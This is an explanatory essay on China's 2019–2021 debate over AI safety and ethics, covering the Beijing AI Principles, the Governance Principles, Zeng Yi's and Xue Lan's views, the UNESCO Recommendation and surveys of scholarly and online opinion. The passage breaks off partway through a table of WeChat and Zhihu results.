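# The Chinese debate on AI safety and ethics, 2019 to 2021

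## Who wrote the 2019 principles and what they say

Between 2019 and 2021, scientists, policy scholars, philosophers and internet users in China argued over what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to people and how the country should govern it. This was before ChatGPT, and most people were thinking of face recognition, driverless cars and service robots, though a few scientists were already considering machines as capable as humans. Much of the debate's vocabulary came from three lists of principles that appeared in May and June 2019. A research institute in Beijing released the Beijing AI Principles, an industry alliance drafted a Joint Pledge, and an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued the Governance Principles.

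### The 2017 plan, the institutions and a word with two meanings

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of the plan concerns research and industry, but *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) lists among the plan's aims that China should become the driving force in defining ethical norms for AI. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of AI laws and norms by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. It also ordered research on civil and criminal liability, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, repeated the call for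 legal and ethical research at a Politburo study session in October 2018 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018).

MOST was responsible for carrying out the plan. In November 2018 it joined the Beijing city government in founding the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS, the state's national research academy), Baidu and ByteDance among its backers. Zeng Yi, a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation, ran BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety. The other leading figure was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. According to the university, he also serves as a counsellor to the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Such double posts are common in China, where academics are often the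 main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, as *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains.

Chinese uses a single term, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) defines safety as preventing harm in general and says security usually implies an adversary. A Chinese official who wants AI to be *anquan* may therefore be thinking of a car that brakes in time, of hackers, or of threats to the state. DigiChina's translators wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the 2017 plan and "secure, reliable, and controllable" in Xi's speech, for what looks like the same stock phrase. By the time of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles, they had settled on "safe/secure".

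### Zeng Yi's survey of the world's principles

Before Zeng Yi drafted any principles for BAAI, he and two colleagues collected 27 existing sets of AI principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018). Thirteen came from academia and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry. They included Google's principles, the OpenAI Charter, a code from the British House of Lords and the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The only Chinese set, the "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles", was on the website of Zeng's own institute, and none came from a Chinese ministry or company. MOST paid for the work through a project on the social ethics of AI.

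The method was simple enough to describe in full. The researchers chose ten topics (humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/ASI) and gave each a handful of keywords. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all tasks; ASI, artificial superintelligence, exceeds them. Since two organisations may express the same concern in different words, the researchers then widened each keyword list with word2vec, a technique that turns every word into a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. They measured the closeness of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors **u** and **v**:

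cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A value near 1 means that the two words appear in similar contexts. For each keyword, the researchers ranked candidate words by this score and kept only those above the first word whose meaning had clearly drifted. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". They counted a set of principles as covering a topic if it contained any word from that topic's list, and measured its coverage as the share of the ten topics it covered.

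A Chinese group, writing in English, gave safety and security separate rows. It listed words such as "cyberattack" and "hacks" under security, and "verification", "controllability" and "human control" under safety.

Zeng and his co-authors concluded that none of the 27 proposals was complete. Their own measure does not quite support this, since one proposal covered all ten topics, though a single mention was enough to count. A better argument for their conclusion is that some proposals contain ideas outside the ten topics. The Montreal Declaration expressed concern for every creature able to feel. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence imagined that an AI might become "a member or a quasi-member of society" by following the organization's guidelines. IBM denied that its systems would realistically attain consciousness. No single text could include all of these ideas, and some of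 them contradict each other. Zeng and his colleagues therefore proposed to link the documents on a searchable website, so that each could fill gaps in the others, rather than adopt any one of them.

They also compared the three kinds of publisher. Companies wrote a good deal about collaboration and less about privacy and security, and governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academics did. The sample included only four government documents, so that last result is weak evidence. The paper's recommendations mattered more for what came next. The researchers found that most of the existing principles did not address AGI or superintelligence, and they recommended long-term planning for both. They also wanted companies to take safety more seriously, and future principles to move from "human-centered" design to a "harmonious" design that would consider humans and future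 AI together.

### The Beijing AI Principles

Much of this reappeared about six months later in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), for which Zeng Yi was the lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released them on 25 May 2019. Some sources, including a journal reprint of BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), give 28 May, but that date cannot be right for the first release. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, is dated 26 May and places the release on Saturday, which was the 25th.

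Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text on the day it was released. Zeng told Xinhua that it reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". That fits with the drafter's work on similar foreign documents over the previous year.

The fifteen principles are in three parts, and seven of them cover research and development. "Do Good" says that AI should benefit humankind and the environment, and "For Humanity" says that it should conform to human values and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. "Be Responsible" requires developers to consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and to act on what they find. "Control Risks" covers the reliability of AI systems, and "Be Ethical" covers fairness, transparency,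 explainability and accountability. "Be Diverse and Inclusive" is about people whom AI applications tend to neglect, and "Open and Share" is about open platforms that would keep a few companies from monopolising data.

Three principles address use. Users should know enough about a system to run it as its designers intended. People affected by a system should give informed consent, and should have a way to withdraw their data or leave the service when something unexpected happens. They should also get education and training to help them adapt psychologically, emotionally and in their technical skills.

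The last five principles cover governance and are more distinctive than the others. One advises caution in promoting AI applications that could have a huge impact on employment. Another calls for a governance system that crosses disciplines, sectors and borders, "so as to avoid malicious AI race", guided by "Optimizing Symbiosis", Zeng's idea that humans, AI and nature should adapt to one another. Two more provide for revising the rules as AI develops and for writing detailed guidelines for particular fields. The fifteenth, "Long-term Planning", encourages researchers to keep studying the possible dangers of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

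The wording about a race in the Beijing principles fits awkwardly with the State Council's 2017 plan, which described AI as a new focus of international competition in which China must seize the initiative. The principles do not specify who might be racing, whether companies or countries, or what would make a race malicious rather than merely fast. The idea probably came from the Asilomar principles on "race avoiding", which Zeng and his colleagues had cited in their 2018 survey and had taken to cover competition between researchers and between nations. If the Beijing clause has the same sense, BAAI, whose founders included MOST, had endorsed a mild warning against the kind of contest that the State Council took for granted.

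### The industry's draft and the ministry's committee

On 31 May, six days after the Beijing release, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft "Joint Pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments until the end of June. The alliance is separate from the similarly named league that endorsed the Beijing text. An academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led its founding in 2017. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge puts the alliance's regular membership at more than 250, with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the vice-chairs. The pledge's eighteen articles cover familiar topics, including fairness, privacy, explainable decisions and retraining for workers whose jobs AI has replaced. Two passages are blunter than anything in the other lists. Article 1 commits signatories to prevent AI "from weakening and replacing humanity's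 position", and Article 5 requires that humans be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly, so that nobody suffers from a loss of control.

The government's version followed on 17 June. Its author was the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会), the Governance Expert Committee for short, and the Chinese text has the title *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), "Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence". Xue Lan chaired the committee. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the principles lists seven members including him:

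| Member | Affiliation in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Tsinghua University |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Zhou Bowen | JD.com, an online retailer |
| Yin Qi | Megvii, a face-recognition company |

Two of the seven had close ties to BAAI. Zeng Yi had just led the drafting of the Beijing principles, and Huang Tiejun was BAAI's first dean, as Peking University announced in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

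Sources disagree about whether the committee was formed in February or March 2019. New America gives March and attributes the date to Xue Lan. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. The committee's parent body was the office that MOST runs to carry out the 2017 plan, which has representatives from fifteen ministries and commissions. That office held its annual work conference on 15 February, according to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. February seems the likelier month because the conference would have been a natural occasion to create the committee, and the members perhaps began work in March. This is an inference, since Murphy does not mention the committee.

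The drafting took at most four months. The committee says it gathered suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. New America says Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations.

The result is shorter than the Beijing text, with eight principles:

1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, and nobody should misuse it.
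2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should remove bias and discrimination at every stage, from data collection to the finished application.
3. **Inclusion and sharing.** AI should be green, narrow the gaps between regions, help disadvantaged groups adapt and not lead to monopolies over data and platforms.
4. **Respect for privacy.** People have a right to know and to choose, and must be able to revoke permission to use their data.
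5. **Safety/security and controllability.** The Chinese heading is 安全可控, with *anquan* as its first half.
6. **Shared responsibility.** An accountability mechanism should settle what developers, users and others each answer for.
7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should work towards a common governance framework, with full respect for one another's principles and practices.
8. **Agile governance.** Regulators should deal with risks as they arise, adjusting in steps, while AI goes on developing.

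Unlike the Beijing drafters, the committee wrote nothing about employment, although in 2017 the State Council had named jobs as the near-term concern. None of the eight principles carries a penalty for violations, a weakness that critics soon raised. In Chinese, the second principle is an unqualified instruction to eliminate bias, but the English version under the committee's name, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adds "as much as possible".

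### Control and future risk, clause by clause

Both groups wanted controllable systems, but they put the idea in different places. The Beijing clause, "Control Risks", calls for improving maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability, and for protecting the data, the AI system itself and "the external environment where the AI system deploys". The English wording separates the two senses of *anquan*, using "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system, and "safety" for the surroundings.

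The committee's fifth principle, like the Beijing clause, calls for reliability, controllability and robustness. It has no list of things to protect but says much more about inspection. Systems should become more transparent and explainable, and people should gradually become able to audit, supervise and trace them. It ends by calling for a capacity to assess and control AI *anquan*, repeating almost word for word a target that the State Council had set for 2025. The Beijing text puts transparency and auditing under "Be Ethical", next to fairness. Zeng and his colleagues had observed in 2018 that one may want transparency either for fairness or to keep a system safe and controllable. The Beijing drafters leaned towards fairness, while the committee leaned towards safety and control, as one would expect of people writing for a ministry that may one day have to supervise the systems.

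Neither group defined control or said who must be able to stop a system, or how quickly. Only the industry alliance's draft mentioned a human taking over from a system.

The two documents differ on international rivalry. The Beijing text refers to a "malicious AI race". The committee's seventh principle encourages dialogue and cooperation across borders but does not mention a race. It also includes a proviso about respecting each country's practices, which the Beijing text lacks.

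The clauses on future risk are the most similar in the two documents. Each comes at the end and combines continuing research with the aim that AI should always remain beneficial. The committee very likely had the Beijing Principles at hand when it wrote its own clause. However, the Beijing Principles name augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, while the committee wrote 未来更高级人工智能, "future, more advanced AI". Both English translations blur this phrase. The committee's own version has "higher level of AI in the future". New America's has "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which applies "future" to the risks instead of the AI and suggests gradual progress more than the Chinese does. The Beijing Principles also say that AI should benefit society and nature, while the committee's text says 人类, humanity, which the English versions translate as "society" or "human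 society".

The committee's clause is vaguer than the one in the Beijing principles, but its wording is firmer. In the English text of the Beijing principles, research on AGI "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "should be considered". The committee's Chinese text is a direct instruction to carry out research and anticipate risks, and its English version uses the words "are required".

The committee most likely left out AGI and superintelligence because more people had to agree on its text. BAAI could publish what its lead drafter and a few friendly institutions would sign, whereas the committee needed wording that lawyers, engineers and two companies would accept, after a public consultation and under a ministry's name. The committee knew of the problem, since Zeng, who put both terms into the Beijing text, was one of its seven members. The omission also doesn't show that the ministry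 rejected the concern, because "more advanced AI" is broad enough to include both. Members' remarks at the launch suggest that not all of them shared Zeng's interests. In Zhang's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), a report in *China Daily*, Xue Lan's examples of new problems are data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and deepfake videos, and Li Renhan says that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". These remarks are only weak evidence of a difference in interests, because a newspaper picks its quotations.

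The mention of AGI in the Beijing text shows only that, by May 2019, a state-backed institute and the country's two best-known universities were willing to endorse a document that included that term and "superintelligence". The principle on AGI was one of fifteen, and it committed them only to encouraging research. Neither group wrote of human extinction, and someone who believed superintelligence was centuries away could have signed either list.

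## How Zeng Yi and Xue Lan thought AI should be governed

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan worked on the Governance Principles together. Zeng, who researches AI modelled on the brain, wanted to know how people should live with machines that might one day have minds, while Xue wanted to know how a government can regulate a technology that changes faster than the law.

### Zeng's case against human-centred principles

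Zeng gave his argument in a 2019 interview with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a research centre at Peking University. Zhu (2022) quotes the main passage in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*. Zeng observed that many AI principles put humans at the centre, and that such principles describe humanity's relationship with nature poorly. He thought they would also become "quite inappropriate" if AI became self-aware or became a moral agent, able to act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. Existing principles only set out how AI must behave, but Zeng thought that in a society shared with such an AI, "human beings also need to transform". He called the goal harmonious symbiosis, which the Beijing AI Principles call "optimizing symbiosis".

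The point about nature is not enough to overturn human-centred ethics, because someone who cares only about people still has reason to protect the rivers and forests that people depend on. The Governance Principles call for green AI but otherwise deal with human well-being. The argument against human-centred ethics therefore depends on conscious AI, which Zeng did not think existed. In his November 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he wrote that we have machines that process information but none that understand. His example was Chinese food-delivery platforms. Their planning algorithms penalised riders for being slower than others, and so pushed them to break traffic rules, without any understanding of what it means to kill someone.

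A sceptic could therefore keep human-centred rules for now and rewrite them if a conscious machine ever appeared. Zeng's best reply would be that people change more slowly than rules do, so they should start early. He did not explain in the interview what this change would involve, but one of his slides hints at something much more demanding than respect for nature. It shows humans becoming more mechanical and machines becoming more human until both become "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", alongside the question of who "WE" will be.

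In the same slides Zeng mapped the rival visions of AI between two poles, "human centric" and "ecology/cosmos centric". Four of the nine matter most here:

| Vision | Whom Zeng associated with it | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred AI | Stanford, Japan | AI should serve and assist people |
| Beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute, MIT | AI, including AGI, should do humanity good |
| Trustworthy AI | The European Union's expert group | AI should be lawful, ethical and robust |
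| Harmonious AI | No one named | Humans, AI and nature should adapt to one another |

The others were responsible, human-compatible and friendly AI, AI for social good, and AI for sustainable development. Zeng appears to have placed both of the 2019 Chinese texts under sustainable development, although he had himself written symbiosis into one of them. Perhaps he recognised that most of the provisions in the two texts have nothing to do with conscious machines.

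### Whether the idea is especially Chinese

Zeng traced harmony back to Confucian writings of about 500 BCE. According to Zhu's summary, Song Bing, who directs the Berggruen Institute's work in China, argued more broadly that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism share a moral root that does not put humans at the centre, and that this is why Chinese people are less suspicious than Westerners of AI as a moral agent.

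Zhu, who reviewed Chinese journal articles on AI ethics up to 2020, found that the scholars interested in long-term questions split into two schools. One questioned human-centred ethics, mostly arguing that Eastern culture supports a different view of AI, while the other defended it. Both schools had inherited the same three teachings, Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism, but they came to opposite conclusions. China's AI industry alliance had sided with the second school in 2019, when its draft pledge included a commitment to defend humanity's position.

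Zeng's own evidence also supports Song's claim less than it seems to. His slide on Confucian harmony lists harmony within the self, the family and government, then among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. The last is clearly his own addition. He also found related ideas in the Japanese concept of *wa*, a peaceful unity within a group, and in Ubuntu, an African philosophy that he summed up as "I am because we are". Harmony can hardly explain what is special about China if Japan and Africa have similar ideas.

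Xue has offered a different explanation for Chinese optimism about AI. He said in July 2026 that Europe and the United States experienced the earlier industrial revolutions first-hand and remember how painful the adjustment was, whereas those technologies were already mature when they reached China. His explanation doesn't rely on philosophy, and it has the advantage of allowing that attitudes could change once AI disrupts Chinese lives. Neither he nor Song has really tested the explanation against the alternatives.

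### What UNESCO kept of harmonious symbiosis

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave Zeng the chance to put his idea into a text that governments would adopt. Its member states decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics, and in March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to draft it. Zeng was one of them, according to *Supporting the implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), from his own International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zhu, drawing on an account by Tian, writes that Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value.

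Zeng had some success at first. "Living in harmony" was one of the values in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which the experts finished in May. The preamble listed the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles from his institute, beside better-known texts such as the Montreal Declaration. After a consultation drew more than 50,000 comments, the experts extended the value to non-humans in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated September. Governments then took over the draft, and "harmony" disappeared before they adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021).

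| Version | Name of the value | What AI should not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Living in harmony | Harmonious coexistence between humans and the natural environment |
| September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | Harmonious coexistence between humans, non-humans and the natural environment |
| November 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment |

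According to Zhu, several Asian and African experts and government representatives had supported Zeng's proposal, but others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The second term, a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy, does not appear in the paragraphs on this value in either 2020 draft, so the delegates were either objecting to a proposed addition or reading the slogan into the word "harmony". The change probably came by the end of April 2021, because the paragraphs on this value come just before paragraph 26, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) shows that from May the negotiators worked on the preamble and paragraph 26 onwards.

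The rapporteur also noted that Britain had asked where one of these paragraphs came from, and the answer was Ubuntu. According to the paragraph, all people are part of something larger than themselves, and it suffers when any of them are brought low. Zeng's slides define Ubuntu in almost the same words. The paragraph was already in the May 2020 draft and remained under the new heading. The final value can therefore be credited to African thought at least as much as to Confucian thought.

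Zhu reports that experts from various countries saw the result as a substantial inclusion of non-Western values. That is fair with regard to interconnectedness, but Zeng wanted symbiosis with AI as well as with nature, and the governments gave him very little on AI. The "non-humans" of the September draft might have included a conscious machine, while the "other living beings" of the final text include one only if it counts as alive. The negotiators also agreed, by what the rapporteur called a strong consensus, that AI systems should not have legal personality. Only Japan asked them to leave the question open.

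The General Conference adopted the text in November 2021. *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), records that Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments at that meeting, but that the substance did not change. All 193 member states agreed to the non-binding Recommendation. The United States was not a member but attended the negotiations.

### Cooperation without agreement on values

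Zeng also co-wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which sets out a theory of how agreements like this might work. The lead authors were Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, who worked at Cambridge, and the other co-authors were Yang Liu and Zhe Liu. The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2019 with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Some of the participants knew of meetings on Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people.

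The researchers thought that mistrust was one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, and that misunderstanding caused more of it than people suppose. They took the State Council's 2017 plan as an example. They read the Chinese text as saying that China should become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations have "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, told an audience that the Chinese government planned to "dominate" the AI industries. The distinction between "a" and "the" is a good one, but the same plan also takes international rivalry for granted.

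They made a similar case about China's social credit system. Western commentators often described it as a single score for every citizen, but it was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and local corruption. The researchers also saw problems beyond misunderstanding. They expected deep disagreements about the individual and the state to remain, and they listed the use of AI to track the Uighur minority among the reasons for mistrust.

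Their solution was to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which groups support the same rule for different reasons. Buddhists and Western liberals disagree about the place of the individual in the cosmos, for example, but can both endorse human rights. Countries would need common rules only in some areas, such as military AI and products that one region makes and another uses. In health care, they might reasonably make different trade-offs. The practical proposals were modest:

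- joint research on where values really differ, and on which rules need to be global;
- good translations of important documents, in both directions;
- major conferences that move between continents;
- exchange programmes for doctoral students and young researchers.

Agreement on wording can hide differences in practice. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had warned that norms acceptable to everyone may become too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answered that a norm supported by several traditions should be sturdier than one with a single foundation, provided that each tradition has substantive reasons for it. They conceded that countries may rank the same principles differently. One of their footnotes notes that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them, so China and a country that wanted to prohibit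 the weapons entirely could both say they favoured a ban.

UNESCO's negotiators reached something close to an overlapping consensus, which supports Wong's worry as much as it supports the reply to it. They could agree on the word "interconnected" because it didn't require anyone to accept Zeng's view of AI.

The researchers also addressed the objection that powerful states and companies have little reason to listen to academics, citing the arms-control experts of the Cold War and the scientists who helped to protect the ozone layer. These precedents show that experts can influence governments, though in both cases the governments had strong reasons of their own to act. The paper left power politics largely to later research. It also warned against loose contrasts between East and West, but a few months later one of Zeng's slides on relations between humans and AI apparently attributed the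 view of AI as a competitor or enemy to "most countries in Western society".

### Xue Lan and agile governance

Xue's question was more immediate, because driverless cars and face recognition need rules before philosophers agree. In 2019 his committee proposed agile governance, which means taking frequent, adjustable steps instead of writing one fixed set of rules. He explained the reasoning more fully in 2026. By then he had new examples from large language models, so not every detail of his explanation applies to 2019, but the problem he described is the same.

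He told the *People's Daily*, in an interview that appears in English in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), that governance tends to lag behind technology because governments have to draft laws carefully. He said this mattered less in the past, when a society had decades or even a century to absorb an invention, but AI can arrive "like a tsunami", and experience with older technologies is of limited use.

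The lag involves more than legislation, because other institutions can also determine how fast a technology spreads. In a speech that month, included in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he compared AI to the early motor car, which was a toy for the rich for its first decade or two and only later acquired suitable roads, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights. He also recalled Californian officials who thought driverless lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys but did not expect to see them soon, because the drivers' unions opposed them.

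Under agile governance, regulators act before they know everything and then correct themselves. In his speech, Xue mentions audits, certification and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale under supervision. Companies would have to turn values such as fairness and transparency into measurable requirements at each stage, from designing a system to monitoring it in use, and accept that the rules may change after they have built the product. Zeng's 2020 slides list seven instruments of agile governance, including law, national and international standards, industry conventions and technical guidelines. Such a range is useful because an agency can revise a guideline much faster than a parliament can amend a law.

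Zeng's example was the use of AI against COVID-19. In an epidemic, a government can't spend three years on a statute for a contact-tracing app, for instance. Under an agile approach, it would let the app start within weeks on provisional terms that fix which data the app may collect, who may see them and when the scheme ends. Officials would then check whether the app finds infections, and tighten the terms or shut it down. Zeng particularly emphasized the end date, noting that very few AI applications announce one before they launch. He also cited a survey of 1,137 people, who felt they could not disregard privacy even during the pandemic.

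The same app shows the risks of this approach. If officials wait for evidence of harm before they tighten the terms, they act too late for people whose data have already leaked. The approach also gives officials a great deal of discretion. They could decide that the emergency is not over, or that the contact data would be useful to the police. A fixed law is harder to adjust, but citizens can read it and complain when someone breaks it. An end date protects people only if the agency that runs the app cannot extend it on its own.

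Agile governance adjusts rules in steps, so it also assumes that mistakes are reversible. Xue seems to accept that some are not. He told the *People's Daily* that loss of control is the most worrying of AI's risks. If AI began to improve itself without human engineers, nobody could know how capable it would become, and he called this "a stage that must be avoided".

### Tsinghua's institute and its forums

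Xue gained a platform for these ideas in April 2020, when Tsinghua approved the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), with him as its head. According to the institute, its academic committee is chaired by Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zeng is the institute's chief scientist in AI ethics and governance, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*.

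The honorary dean was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister with diplomatic experience that Xue and Yao lacked. In 2019 she had led the drafting of another set of AI principles, which included the idea that AI should be safe, secure and controllable. The cross-cultural paper cites a 2019 work by "Ying", almost certainly Fu, for its claims that competition may lead countries to invest too little in safety and that China's AI plans mainly serve domestic needs. Her centre at Tsinghua has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Singer and colleagues cite a February 2025 article in which she still argued that cooperation on AI safety "must transcend geopolitical interference". Coming from a former diplomat, this is also a case for giving China a say in how AI is governed, though the argument about safety doesn't depend on her motives.

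I-AIIG held its first international forum on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme as a partner. The subject was cooperation after COVID-19. Tsinghua University (2020) reported that the speakers included officials from three Chinese ministries, the head of the International Telecommunication Union and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers argued that the pandemic had made AI both more useful and more troubling. Hospitals and governments were using it for diagnosis, contact tracing and face recognition, and people were asking whether the benefits justified the risks.

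The second forum took place on 4 and 5 December 2021, less than two weeks after UNESCO's General Conference ended. The forum's theme was a "balanced and inclusive" system of governance. The Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 experts and representatives from 20 countries, and three million views of the livestream. Song and Luan (2021), in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*, report that Yao said theorists should turn to powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection. He added that good governance would unlock more of AI's potential and make it more secure. Like the Governance Principles, he presented regulation and progress as supporting each other. Neither forum's theme included the dangers of superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute had been raising for years.

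### The two men in 2025 and 2026

Both men now speak openly about those dangers, and their institutions have also turned to AI safety. In February 2025, I-AIIG co-hosted the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua and BAAI and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng all helped to build it. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test AI models itself, and they suspected that the government backed it largely to have a voice in international discussions. Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does appear to evaluate Chinese models. He still hopes for symbiosis, but according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*,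 he described three possible futures for AI in a lecture in the 2025–26 academic year, as a tool, a partner or an adversary. Xue still chairs the national expert committee and heads I-AIIG, and in May 2026 he took part in a discussion of advanced AI on Capitol Hill at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. When the *People's Daily* asked him two months later about the idea of AI as a partner, he replied that humanity must keep ultimate control.

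## What scholars and internet users worried about, and the turn to binding rules

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan sat on official committees, but by 2020 hundreds of less prominent scholars were also publishing on AI ethics, and many people were arguing about it online. They worried mostly about familiar problems, such as privacy, unfair treatment and lost jobs, and seldom wrote about their own government's use of AI. In 2021 China began to adopt binding rules on some of these problems, partly in response to public complaints.

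### What the journals covered

Zhu's review is the most careful count of academic writing. Zhu searched China's main journal database for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics") in articles published from 2011 to 2020 in journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. The search produced 328 results, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu discarded 66 as irrelevant, read the other 262 line by line, and tagged every ethical issue, real-life example and proposed remedy. One article could have many tags.

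| Concern | Count |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality | 95 |
| Human agency | 88 |
| Responsibility | 58 |
| Security | 50 |
| Freedom | 49 |
| Autonomy | 42 |
| Unemployment | 41 |
| Legality | 39 |
| Transparency | 37 |

Much of the worry about equality was economic. Scholars often mentioned 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers", in which a shopping site profiles its users and charges them different prices for the same thing. They also feared that AI would turn technology companies into monopolies. They mentioned racist and sexist algorithms only briefly. The "human agency" category covered more philosophical questions, such as whether a person could marry an AI or whether a machine could be a moral agent. Nearly half of the tags under security concerned national security, including deepfakes that a hostile power might use for propaganda, so the heading covered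 both senses of *anquan*, safety and security.

The order of the list depends on how Zhu defined the categories. For example, Zhu lists agency and autonomy separately, but combined they would probably have ranked above privacy.

Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed a remedy. The most popular was structural reform (73), which included ethics committees, algorithm audits, penalties and subsidies. New legislation followed (69), then a clearer definition of values (64) and ethical principles (52). International cooperation, on which Zeng and Xue spent so much of their time, came last with 23. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars preferred binding law to weak principles. The gap between 69 and 52 is modest, though, and Jiang (2025), in *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, got a different result from 844 Chinese articles published between 2015 and 2024. Moral standards and responsible use were the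 leading proposals in both China and the European Union, although Chinese scholars relied more on legislation than Europeans did. A language model sorted Jiang's articles, and about 28% of the checks on its Chinese results fell below Jiang's benchmark, so neither study establishes which remedy Chinese scholars preferred.

Only seven of Zhu's 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, partly because Zhu searched a social science index. Jiang included science journals, which supplied 139 of the 844 articles. Even so, the people who built AI systems wrote a small part of the Chinese literature on AI ethics.

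### What people wrote on WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, compared posts on WeChat, a messaging app on which organisations and individuals also publish articles, with posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with students and technology workers. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they had 395 WeChat posts and 372 Zhihu posts (three answers to each of 124 questions). They recorded who had written each post, whether the writer saw risks or benefits, and up to three reasons.

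| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers (47.1%) | General public (65.3%) |
| **Overall view of AI** | | |
| Risky | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both risky and beneficial | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |
| **Share of concerns** | | |
| Responsibility | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
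| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
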